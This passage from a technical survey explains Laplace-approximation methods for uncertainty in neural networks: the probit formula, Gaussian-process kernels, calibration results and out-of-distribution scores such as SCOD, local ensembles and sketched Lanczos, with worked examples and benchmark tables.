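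Linearisation thus corrects the poor predictions that sampling causes, but it does not reliably improve on the trained network. On CIFAR-10, its calibration was worse than the trained network's. It beat sampling on all eight small classification datasets, but the trained network had a lower negative log-likelihood than linearisation on five of them. Four of those differences were slight, but on a dataset of handwritten digits the negative log-likelihood was 0.094 for the trained network and 0.250 for linearisation.

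Sampling fails because the Gaussian does not account for the network being nonlinear in its weights, and it can work if either the Gaussian or the network is changed. Roy and colleagues' Laplace diffusion replaces the Gaussian and keeps the original network. Last-layer Laplace avoids the problem because the outputs are already linear in the last layer's weights, so the linearised predictive is exact.

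### From a variance to a class probability

In classification, the Gaussian over logits still has to become a probability. With two classes and a single logit $a$ of mean $m$ and variance $v$, the quantity to compute is the average of the logistic function $s(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$:

$$p(y=1\mid x,D)\approx\int s(a)\,\mathcal N(a;\,m,\,v)\,da$$

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses an old approximation to this integral. The logistic function $s$ closely resembles $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, also called the probit function. The approximation $s(a)\approx\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\;a)$ scales the input so that both curves have the same slope at zero.

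Now $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$ is the probability that independent Gaussian noise of variance $8/\pi$ is smaller than $a$. Averaging over $a$ gives the probability that $a$ minus this noise is positive. The difference is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v+8/\pi$, so

$$\int\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a\right)\mathcal N(a;\,m,\,v)\,da=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{8/\pi+v}}\right)$$

Converting $\Phi$ back to the logistic function gives the probit formula:

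$$p(y=1\mid x,D)\approx s(z),\qquad z=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}$$

For a logit of 4 with variance 0, the denominator is 1 and the probability is 98.2 percent. With variance 25, the denominator is $\sqrt{10.8}=3.29$, so $z=1.22$ and the probability falls to 77.1 percent. The exact integral is 77.4 percent. The two-pixel image with both pixels lit, whose logit has a variance of 9.06, gets a probability of 87 percent instead of 98.

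The formula divides the logit by a positive number, so a larger variance moves the probability towards 50 percent but never past it, and the predicted class stays the same. This holds even without the probit approximation, for the exact integral over a Gaussian centred on the trained logit. Kristiadi and colleagues count it as an advantage, because adding the uncertainty estimate cannot lower accuracy. Since the estimate leaves accuracy unchanged, it helps only with decisions that depend on confidence, such as passing doubtful cases to a person. The probability also merges the two kinds of uncertainty. A logit of 1.22 with no variance gives the same 77 percent, so anyone deciding whether more data would help needs $v$ itself.

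With more than two classes, the extended probit approximation divides each logit by its own factor $\sqrt{1+\pi v_k/8}$, where $v_k$ is that logit's variance, and then applies the softmax. This can change the predicted class, sometimes wrongly. Suppose two classes have independent logits with means 2 and 1.5 and variances 10 and 0. The formula shrinks the first logit to 0.90 and so predicts the second class. But the difference between the logits has a mean of 0.5, so the exact integral gives the first class the higher probability. The formula also ignores covariance between logits, so it shrinks them even when their variance comes from shifts they all share, which leave the softmax unchanged. Daxberger and colleagues still found it the best compromise between quality and computation for last-layer Laplace. Sampling logits from their Gaussian was sometimes better but took more computation,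 and the Laplace bridge, which returns a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, usually did worse.

### The Gaussian-process view

The linearised predictive can be computed without the weights' covariance matrix at all. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. Under a prior with precision $\delta$ on the weights, the linear expansion defines such a process, and Immer and colleagues derive its kernel:

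$$k(x,x')=\frac1\delta\,J(x)\,J(x')^\top$$

Two inputs have a large covariance if the same weights influence both predictions. Learning the label of one then narrows the plausible predictions for the other. For a network with one output, the posterior variance at a new input $x$ is

$$v(x)=k(x,x)-k_N^\top\left(K+\Lambda^{-1}\right)^{-1}k_N$$

Here $k_N$ contains the kernel between $x$ and each of the $N$ training inputs, $K$ is the kernel among the training inputs, and $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of their output curvatures. The first term is the variance before training, and the second is the part that the training data removes.

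For the two-pixel image with both pixels lit, the prior variance is $9\times2=18$. The kernel is 9 between this image and each training image, and also between any two training images. The output curvature at 98 percent confidence is 0.0177, so each training image counts as an observation with a noise variance of 56.6. Together, the 1,000 images reduce the variance by 8.94, to 9.06. This matches $J\Sigma J^\top$ because the two expressions are algebraically identical. An input whose Jacobian is perpendicular to those of all the training inputs would keep its whole prior variance.

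The kernel form inverts a matrix with one row for each training input (or ten, if there are ten classes) instead of one for each weight, so it suits networks with many weights and little data. For large datasets, Immer and colleagues compute the kernel on a random subset of the training inputs, and found that as few as 50 improved on the trained network alone. With the prior and the curvatures fixed, leaving out training points can widen the error bars but not narrow them, whereas KFAC can do either.

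With 3,200 training images, the Gaussian-process version had the best calibration in their comparison, with an ECE of 0.007 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.017 on CIFAR-10. The linearised predictive with KFAC had 0.012 and 0.084. They attribute the improvement to the full covariance that the kernel form retains. The two methods also used different amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause, but it suggests that KFAC accounts for some of the poor calibration in the table above.

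### Gaps between clusters of data

Error bars should widen wherever data is missing, including between two groups of training points. Foong and colleagues tested this with a noisy sine wave observed only in two separate intervals. They compared the linearised Laplace approximation with mean-field variational inference, which fits a Gaussian with independent weights by optimisation instead of computing it from curvature. Their reference was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approaches the exact posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the linearised Laplace approximation both gave narrow error bars at the data and wider ones in the gap. The mean-field error bars were about as narrow in the gap as at the data. Sampling from the Laplace Gaussian produced error bars so wide that they would have filled the whole plot.

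Independent weights are the cause. For the function to vary in the gap and still pass through the data on both sides, a change in one weight must be compensated by changes in others. Foong and colleagues prove the point for a network with one hidden ReLU layer, fixed input weights and independent output weights. Its output variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i\operatorname{Var}[w_i]\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2+\operatorname{Var}[b]$$

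where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$ and $b$ is the output bias. Each squared term is a convex function of $x$, and so is their sum. A convex function cannot be higher in the middle of an interval than at both ends, so this variance cannot rise in a gap. The same proof covers a diagonal last-layer Laplace approximation of such a network, which also treats the output weights as independent. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks (2019)* extends the comparison to inputs with five dimensions. Along the line between two clusters, mean-field inference and dropout were often more confident than at the clusters, while exact inference in the limit of infinitely wide networks gave larger uncertainty there.

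Foong and colleagues also built a test from real regression data. They sorted each dataset by one input feature, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third, and repeated this for every feature. On most datasets the gap hardly mattered. On two it was severe, as the average log-likelihood per test point shows for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units (higher is better):

| Method | Energy, ordinary split | Energy, gap | Naval, ordinary split | Naval, gap |
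|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field inference | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |
| Sampled Laplace | −2.77 | −14.1 | 3.19 | 2.2 |

Linearised Laplace avoided the worst failures, but a fall from 6.40 to −15.7 means its error bars in the gap were still much too narrow. Sampled Laplace did better on the naval gap, probably because its error bars were too wide everywhere, as its poor result on the ordinary split suggests.

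These experiments used tanh units because the linearised method gave erratic error bars with ReLU units. The derivative of a ReLU jumps as the unit switches on, so the Jacobian jumps too, and the width of the error bar changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs even though the trained network's output is continuous.

### Far from the data

For binary classifiers, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a Gaussian over the weights prevents the growing confidence on scaled-up inputs that Hein and colleagues found in ReLU networks. The simplest version of their theorem gives a Gaussian only to the last layer's weights. It assumes a fixed ReLU network that computes features $\phi(x)$, a logit that is linear in those features, and a Gaussian over the last-layer weights with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The Gaussian need not be a Laplace approximation. Confidence comes from the probit formula.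 Then for every input $x$,

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}s\big(|z(\alpha x)|\big)\le s\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$.

The proof uses the fact that, once the scaled input has reached its final linear region, the features grow in proportion to $\alpha$. The logit $\mu^\top\phi$ and its standard deviation $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}$ therefore grow at the same rate, so their ratio levels off. A second version of the theorem covers a Gaussian over all the weights. Its bound also depends on how strongly the weights affect the slope of the logit in the outermost region.

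A confidence bounded below 100 percent can still be far too high. In the two-pixel classifier, $\lVert\mu\rVert=4$ and the smallest variance is 0.056, so the bound is about two parts in a trillion below 1. As the image with both pixels lit gets brighter, its confidence approaches 89 percent, even though the data provide no information about half of the evidence in it. More training data lowers the smallest variance and moves the bound closer to 1. If $\Sigma$ has zero variance in some direction, as in the active subspaces of Edeling and Coveney, the bound is 1 and doesn't limit the confidence.

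Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a wider prior lowers confidence at every input, not only at those far from the training data. They chose the prior variance to keep confidence high on validation data and low on images of random noise. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the trained network averaged 98.9 percent confidence on noise scaled up a hundredfold, and last-layer Laplace averaged 50.6 percent. For two classes of MNIST digits, the figures were 100.0 and 67.5 percent. Last-layer Laplace also lowered average confidence on the real test digits, from 99.9 to 79.4 percent, without changing any of the predicted classes.

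The theorem does not extend to more than two classes, and the results with ten classes are mixed. On noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000, last-layer Laplace had an average confidence of 17.4 percent for CIFAR-10, close to the 10 percent that would indicate complete uncertainty. For MNIST its average confidence was 99.9 percent, which KFAC over all layers reduced to 55.6 percent. These tests favour the method because the prior was tuned on random noise in every case. Real images also cannot be scaled without limit, so the theorem rules out one extreme failure but does not cover unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values.

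### Calibration in practice

The broadest evidence on calibration as of 2021 comes from Daxberger and colleagues. Their default method, last-layer Laplace with KFAC and the probit formula, kept the trained network's accuracy and had the lowest ECE of all the methods compared on the ordinary test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The other methods included mean-field inference and deep ensembles, which average several networks trained from different random starting weights. On rotated digits and corrupted photographs, every Bayesian method was better calibrated than the trained network alone. A last-layer version that used the empirical Fisher was the best calibrated on these altered images, despite the theoretical objections to that matrix, but it was slightly less well calibrated on ordinary test images.

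They also tested Laplace on five datasets whose test data differs from the training data in realistic ways, such as tissue slides from other hospitals and satellite images from other regions and years. Laplace was much better calibrated than the trained network and competitive with ensembles. However, it only roughly matched temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on validation data. Because that constant is the same for every input, this result is weak evidence that Laplace's input-specific variances are right.

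Applying the approximation to only the last layer of a trained network usually worked better than applying it to all layers. Daxberger and colleagues attribute this to less underfitting. The last-layer approximation is also much faster. Kristiadi and colleagues measured the time to predict the CIFAR-10 test set as 1.2 seconds with the trained network, 1.7 seconds with last-layer Laplace and 151 seconds with 20 networks sampled from a KFAC posterior.

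### How uncertainty shrinks with more data

*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) measures how fast epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows. It takes the entropy of the averaged prediction as total uncertainty and the average entropy of the individual predictions as aleatoric uncertainty. The difference is epistemic uncertainty, which is large when the individual networks are confident but disagree.

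Under the linearised Laplace approximation, the posterior variance has been reported to shrink at a rate approaching $1/N$ for $N$ training examples, the classical rate for models whose parameters the data can identify. Parameter directions that the data does not constrain are an exception. In the two-pixel example, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 4,000 images cuts the logit variance from 0.056 to 0.014 for a familiar image, but only from 9.06 to 9.01 for the image with both pixels lit.

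Rosso and colleagues measured uncertainty with dropout, ensembles and sampling methods, and found that it followed power laws $N^\gamma$ in the dataset size $N$, with exponents that depended on the method, architecture and training procedure. When they combined dropout with an optimiser that seeks flat minima, the exponent was positive, so epistemic uncertainty rose with more data. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty is usually not negligible even with large datasets. In some experiments, the evidence for a power law comes from a narrow range of dataset sizes, such as four subsets of CIFAR-10 that differ in size by at most a factor of four.

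Rosso and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to the low-rank adapters of a pretrained language model and found that epistemic uncertainty did not decline as they used more of the fine-tuning data. They suspect that pretraining on so much data leaves little for fine-tuning to change. Another possible reason is that the fine-tuning data adds little curvature compared with the prior, so the posterior stays about as wide as the prior however many examples there are.

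### Skipping the posterior over weights

Every method so far builds a Gaussian over weights, then converts it into predictions. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, May 2026) applies Laplace's method directly to the predictive probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a new label $\hat y$ is the evidence for the training data with the pair $(x,\hat y)$ added, divided by the evidence for the training data alone. The method adds the network's own prediction to the training set and refits. The log probability is approximately the change in the log-likelihood between the two fits, plus the change in the log prior, minus half the change in the log determinant of the curvature.

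The coin with nine heads in ten tosses shows why the ratio of evidences can be more accurate. Under the flat prior on the logit, the exact probability that the next toss is heads is 0.9. The Gaussian posterior with the probit formula gives 0.86 because it misses the long tail towards large logits. To compute the ratio, we refit the model with ten heads in eleven tosses. The log-likelihood changes from −3.251 to −3.351 and the curvature from 0.900 to 0.909, which gives a probability of 0.900. Both evidences contain nearly the same error, and the division cancels most of it. However, the same calculation for tails gives 0.104, so the two probabilities add up to 1.004 instead of 1.

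In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a flat prior, the new method reproduces the old one. Adding the model's own prediction to the data does not change the weights, and it multiplies the determinant by $1+J\Sigma J^\top/\sigma^2$, so the result depends on the same output variance as before. Any improvement must therefore come from how a network differs from this model.

Refitting a network for every prediction is impractical, so Rodemann and colleagues also derive an approximation that avoids refitting. They report better calibration than classical Laplace approximations on simulated and real data, without the computation that sampling requires. They test the method only on regression, not on the image classifiers for which sampling fails most severely.

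## Scores based on how weight changes move the output

The linearised predictive gives each input a covariance matrix for its outputs, $V(x)=J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$, but a detector needs a single number to compare with a threshold. One possible score is the sum of the output variances on the diagonal of $V$. Another measures how much the predicted distribution would change if the weights moved within their plausible range. The two scores can differ greatly when a classifier is confident.

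### The expected change in a prediction

SCOD, short for Sketching Curvature for OoD Detection, measures the change in the predicted distribution. Sharma and colleagues take a random weight change $\Delta$ from the Laplace Gaussian and average the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. To second order, this divergence is $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F(x)\Delta$, where $F(x)$ is the input Fisher. The average then has a closed form, so there is no need to sample weights:

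$$\mathbb E\!\left[\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F(x)\,\Delta\right]=\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(F(x)\,\mathbb E[\Delta\Delta^\top]\right)=\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(F(x)\,\Sigma\right)$$

SCOD's score is $\operatorname{Tr}(F(x)\Sigma)$, without the factor of one half. The preprint's covariance is half that of a standard Laplace posterior with twice the prior variance, so the score ranks inputs in the same order under either covariance. The conference version uses the standard covariance.

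Since $F(x)=J^\top F_{\text{output}}J$, the score equals $\operatorname{Tr}(F_{\text{output}}V(x))$, the output covariance weighted by the output Fisher. In regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, this is the sum of the output variances divided by $\sigma^2$. For two classes and a single logit with variance $v$, it is $p(1-p)\,v$. For a softmax with fixed probabilities $p_k$, it works out as

$$\operatorname{Tr}(F_{\text{output}}V)=\sum_k p_k\operatorname{Var}\!\Big[f_k-\sum_j p_jf_j\Big]$$

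The score depends only on how much each logit differs from the average logit, so a weight change that raises all logits equally adds nothing to it. This is correct because such a change leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Why the posterior matters

Take a regression model with two weights, a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 1. Suppose that the output's gradient with respect to the weights is $(1,0)$ at all 100 training inputs. The posterior covariance is then

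$$\Sigma=\left[100\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\right]^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1/101&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Three test inputs show how the score differs from the squared length of the gradient, which here is the trace of the input Fisher:

| Gradient at the test input | Squared length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 0.0099 |
| $(3,0)$ | 9 | 0.089 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 1 |

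Squared length ranks $(3,0)$ highest, even though its prediction depends only on a weight that the training data determines. It also gives $(0,1)$ the same score as the training inputs. The posterior weighting identifies $(0,1)$ as the input that depends on an untrained weight.

The score depends on the gradient's size as well as its direction. A gradient of $(0,0.2)$ points entirely along the untrained weight but scores only 0.04, less than the score for $(3,0)$. This is correct for the variance of a prediction, but it means an OOD input can go undetected if the network responds to it only weakly.

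### Computing the score for a large network

Neither $F(x)$ nor $\Sigma$ fits in memory for a large network, so SCOD works with factors of the two Fisher matrices. The input Fisher factors as $F(x)=LL^\top$, where $L$ has one row per weight and one column per output. Each column takes one backward pass to compute. For a single logit, $L$ is the logit's gradient multiplied by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of the dataset Fisher and $h_i$ the corresponding eigenvalues of $NF_D$, the total data curvature. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, gives

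$$\Sigma=\frac1\delta\left(I-\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+\delta}\,u_iu_i^\top\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the prior precision. The score is therefore

$$\operatorname{Tr}(F(x)\Sigma)=\frac1\delta\left(\lVert L\rVert^2-\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+\delta}\,\lVert u_i^\top L\rVert^2\right)$$

with $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ for the sum of squared entries. The first term is the uncertainty under the prior alone, and each term in the sum subtracts what the data determined along one direction. For the gradient $(3,0)$, the formula gives $9-\tfrac{100}{101}\times9=0.089$, as before.

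The sum can have as many terms as the number of training examples times the number of outputs, but SCOD keeps only the terms with the $k$ largest eigenvalues. Each term subtracts a nonnegative amount from the score, so dropping terms can raise the score but never lower it. Sharma and colleagues consider this the safer direction for an error. They bound the error by a sum over all the dropped eigenvalues. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular, the error also has a tighter bound of $h_{k+1}/(h_{k+1}+\delta)$ times the prior term $\lVert L\rVert^2/\delta$.

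Overestimating uncertainty can harm a detector because the overestimate differs between inputs. At rank zero, the two-weight model's score is the squared length of the gradient, so $(3,0)$ looks the most unfamiliar of the three. A detector with too low a rank may therefore flag inputs with large gradients whether or not they are new.

To find the leading eigenvectors in a single pass through the training data, SCOD uses matrix sketching, which compresses a matrix by multiplying it by random matrices. For each training example, it computes the factor $L_n$ and adds two products to running totals:

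$$Y\leftarrow Y+\tfrac1N L_n(\Omega L_n)^\top,\qquad W\leftarrow W+\tfrac1N(\Psi L_n)L_n^\top$$

$\Omega$ and $\Psi$ are random matrices with $T$ rows in total. By the end of the pass, the method has computed $Y=F_D\Omega^\top$ and $W=\Psi F_D$ without ever forming the dataset Fisher $F_D$. The columns of $Y$ are random combinations of the columns of $F_D$, so they lie mostly in the span of its leading eigenvectors, and $W$ is used to recover the eigenvalues within that span.

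The sketch needs $T$ numbers per weight, and Sharma and colleagues follow a recommendation to set $T$ to at least $6k+4$. With 10 million weights and rank $k = 50$, the minimum is 304 numbers per weight, or about 12 GB in total, while the final eigenvectors take 2 GB. To avoid storing $\Omega$ and $\Psi$ in full, they build these matrices from random sign flips, a cosine transform and a random selection of rows.

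Truncation never underestimates the score when the eigenvectors are exact, but a sketch returns approximate eigenvectors, so its score can be too low. In the two-weight model, for example, tilting the sketched eigenvector 10 degrees towards the untrained weight, with its eigenvalue unchanged, would lower the score of $(0,1)$ from 1 to 0.97.

### How well SCOD detected unfamiliar inputs

Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on three regression and three classification problems:

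- Wine: predicting the quality of red wines from their chemistry, with white wines as OOD data.
- Rotated MNIST: predicting the angle of a handwritten 2, with other angles and other digits as OOD data.
- TaxiNet: estimating an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from a wing camera. The training images came from a flight simulator at 9 am in clear weather, and the OOD images from other times of day and cloudy weather.
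- Binary MNIST: telling 0 from 1, with other digits and clothing as OOD data.
- MNIST: classifying the digits 0 to 4, with the remaining digits and clothing as OOD data.
- CIFAR-10: classifying five of the ten classes with a downloaded network, with small ImageNet photographs as OOD data.

They compared SCOD with local ensembles (described below), a KFAC Laplace approximation with sampled weights, and an ensemble of five separately trained networks. The plain baseline was the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. The regression networks output no probabilities, so the baseline there was a constant with an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROCs were:

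| Problem | SCOD | SCOD, last layers | Local ensembles | KFAC Laplace | Five networks | Plain baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.933 | 0.945 | 0.870 | 0.500 |
| Rotated MNIST | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.677 | 0.779 | 0.788 | 0.500 |
| TaxiNet | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.842 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Binary MNIST | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.958 |
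| CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.920 | – | 0.922 |

SCOD helped most in regression, where the network's output contains no uncertainty estimate. In classification, it scored at most 0.013 higher than entropy. On CIFAR-10, the full version had the lowest AUROC of all the methods. The last-layer version had the highest, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to how many of the flagged inputs are really OOD, was 0.905, compared with 0.917 for entropy.

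Restricting SCOD to the last layers improved the AUROC on every problem except wine. On the two largest networks, TaxiNet and CIFAR-10, the restricted version also had a higher rank, because the saved memory allowed a rank of 20 instead of 7 on TaxiNet and 30 instead of 12 on CIFAR-10. In another test on the CIFAR-10 network, Sharma and colleagues kept the sketch settings fixed and varied only the share of layers. An intermediate share worked best for house numbers and ImageNet photographs, while the final linear layer alone worked best for the five unused CIFAR-10 classes. The result for the unused classes is hard to interpret because the downloaded network, including its earlier layers, had been trained on all ten classes.

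They suggest that early layers compute generic features useful for any natural image, so their curvature contains little information about novelty. The sketch is also less accurate for a larger matrix, which would hurt the version that uses all layers even if the early layers were informative.

On rotated MNIST, increasing the rank improved detection, with diminishing returns. The sketch size $T$ made little difference as long as it met the recommended minimum for the chosen rank. The prior variance also made little difference unless it was very small, because the leading eigenvalues are so much larger than $\delta$ that $h_i/(h_i+\delta)$ is close to 1 for most reasonable priors.

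In a separate test on TaxiNet, Sharma and colleagues checked whether the score predicts the network's mistakes. They used clear-weather images from throughout the day and counted an image as OOD if the network's error on it exceeded a threshold. SCOD did about as well as the ensemble and better than the other methods that work on a trained network.

SCOD was much faster than sampling weights, but its extra backward passes made it slower than running the network alone. On CIFAR-10, the network alone took 11 milliseconds per image, compared with 57 for SCOD on the last layers, 141 for SCOD on the whole network and 840 for KFAC with sampling.

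### Local ensembles

If the prior hardly matters, the factors $h_i/(h_i+\delta)$ could simply be set to 1. Doing so gives a score close to that of Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*. They take the gradient $g(x)$ of the prediction with respect to the weights, remove its components along the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, and measure what remains:

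$$\mathcal E(x)=\left\lVert g(x)-\sum_{i=1}^k u_i\,(u_i^\top g(x))\right\rVert$$

To first order, this score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction when the weights move at random in the remaining directions. Moving in these directions barely changes the training loss, so the perturbed networks form a local ensemble that fits the training data about equally well. In the two-weight model with $k=1$, the scores are 0 for $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$, and 1 for $(0,1)$.

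Madras and colleagues argue that the Laplace approximation breaks down for underdetermined networks because its variance contains the terms $(u_i^\top g)^2/h_i$, which become infinite as $h_i$ goes to zero. This objection applies to a Laplace approximation without a prior. A prior with precision $\delta$ changes the denominator to $h_i+\delta$, so a flat direction contributes a finite variance. The Laplace approximation and local ensembles still differ in directions that the data partly determine. If $h_i=\delta$, the Laplace approximation halves the prior variance in that direction, while a local ensemble keeps all of it or none.

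The choice of $k$ therefore matters more for local ensembles than for SCOD, where keeping an exact eigenvector with almost no curvature does no harm because its factor is close to zero. In local ensembles, the score includes directions that the data determined if $k$ is too small, and leaves out directions that the data did not determine if $k$ is too large. On a small regression problem, 2 eigenvectors were enough for an AUROC above 0.9, and 10 worked best.

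To check the link with real ensembles, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on each of four small regression datasets. They compared the local score, averaged over the 20 networks, with the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. The correlations were 0.50, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.87. Curvature around one solution is therefore a fairly good predictor of how much other solutions disagree, at least in small networks.

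They also tested underdetermination directly by adding features to these datasets that were linear combinations of existing ones. A network could fit the training data equally well using either the old or the new features. At test time, they sometimes drew the new features independently, which broke the linear relationship. Local ensembles detected the inputs with independently drawn features better than three baselines based on the distance to the nearest known example.

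The results were much less consistent on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs annotated with attributes. Madras and colleagues trained each classifier only on images in which the label, such as "male", agreed with a second attribute, such as wearing eyeglasses. The classifiers got 90 to 98 percent of the images wrong when the two attributes disagreed, so these were the images to detect. The gradient can be that of the prediction or that of the loss. The true label is unknown at test time, so the loss version computes a score for each possible label and keeps the smallest. The AUROCs, with 3,000 eigenvectors, were:

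| Score | Male, eyeglasses | Male, hat | Attractive, eyeglasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Local ensemble, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Local ensemble, prediction gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |

Neither version worked in all four cases, and a user would not know in advance which to choose. The loss version closely follows the softmax baseline because it multiplies the logit's projected gradient by the baseline's score, one minus the top probability. This factor arises because the derivative of a two-class loss with respect to the logit has size $1-p$ or $p$, depending on the label, and the loss version keeps the smaller one.

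Madras and colleagues chose $k$ partly to limit storage and note that more eigenvectors would sometimes have helped.

### The Delta method

Statisticians use the Delta method to find the variance of a quantity computed from estimated parameters. It multiplies the parameters' covariance on both sides by the quantity's derivatives with respect to those parameters. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to the class probabilities. The resulting score is a standard deviation for each probability, which is easier to interpret than a KL divergence.

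The method keeps the curvature of the $k$ leading eigenvectors and gives every other direction the curvature of the weight-decay penalty, so those directions keep their prior variance instead of being projected out. When the smallest retained eigenvalue was close to the weight-decay rate, ignoring the remaining eigenvalues caused almost no error, even with far fewer eigenvectors than weights. Storage is again $k$ numbers per weight.

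Nilsen and colleagues tried the method on two convolutional networks with about 93,000 and 123,000 weights, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared covariances computed from the Hessian, the empirical Fisher and a combination of the two. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues that varied with the random starting weights. After they corrected these, the Hessian's uncertainty estimates correlated perfectly with the empirical Fisher's.

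This agreement may not extend to other networks, given Kunstner and colleagues' objections to the empirical Fisher. The weight-decay rate of 0.01 gives a prior precision of 500 for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, twenty times that of the example in the first section. The CIFAR-10 network reached only 70 percent accuracy on its training data. It had not memorised the labels, so its residuals did not vanish as they would in a larger network with less regularisation.

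On average, wrong predictions had a larger standard deviation than correct ones, which Nilsen and colleagues take as a sign that the measure adds information to the classification. But this result could arise even if the logit variance $v$ were the same for every image. For two classes, the variance of the probability is $p^2(1-p)^2v$, and the factor in front of $v$ is larger when the network is less confident, as it usually is when its prediction is wrong.

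A comparison with another estimate of the same variance is more informative. The bootstrap provides one by retraining a network on many resampled versions of the training set and measuring how much the predictions vary. *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap in Deep Learning* (Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues, 2021) used the bootstrap to validate the Delta method, which took a fifth as much computation time.

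### Sketched Lanczos

SCOD, local ensembles and the Delta method all store at least one number per weight for each unit of rank. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, remove most of this storage. Their score is the variance of the logits over the directions that the data left undetermined:

$$\lVert J(x)\rVert^2-\lVert J(x)\,U\rVert^2$$

The columns of $U$ are the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the GGN. This score equals the squared local-ensemble score, summed over the outputs, with the GGN in place of the Hessian.

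The Lanczos algorithm needs only its last two vectors to produce the next one. In exact arithmetic, all the vectors would be perpendicular, but rounding errors make the algorithm find the same eigenvectors repeatedly. The usual fix is to make each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, which requires keeping them all in memory. Miani and colleagues skip this step while the algorithm runs. They use a random transform to compress each vector from $P$ numbers, one per weight, to $s$ numbers, discard the original, and make the short vectors perpendicular at the end. For a new input, they compress the gradients in the same way and compare them with the short vectors.

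This order of operations provably gives nearly the same score if $s$ is large enough. The required $s$ grows with the rank and the number of outputs, but only logarithmically with the number of weights. Scoring then takes memory for $P+s(k+1)$ numbers instead of $kP$. For a network with 10 million weights, rank $k=100$ and $s=10{,}000$, that is 11 million numbers (44 MB) instead of a billion (4 GB).

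The saving introduces noise, and the guarantee limits this noise only to a fraction of the gradient's squared length. The score is the difference between two possibly large numbers, so a small relative error in either can matter. In the two-weight model, an error of 10 percent of the squared length could raise the score of $(3,0)$ from 0 to 0.9, close to the correct score of 1 for $(0,1)$.

In practice, the benefit of a higher rank usually outweighed the noise. Miani and colleagues limited each method to the memory needed for three numbers per weight, which allowed a rank of 3 for the ordinary low-rank methods and between 30 and 132 for their own, depending on the network. The table gives AUROCs for networks with 16,000 weights (MNIST), 44,000 (Fashion-MNIST), 272,000 (CIFAR-10) and 3.9 million (CelebA). KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The held-out CelebA faces have eyeglasses,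 a moustache or a beard.

| Training data and OOD data | Sketched Lanczos | Low-rank Laplace | Local ensembles, GGN | SCOD | Diagonal Laplace | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MNIST, KMNIST | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
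| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| CelebA, food photographs | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
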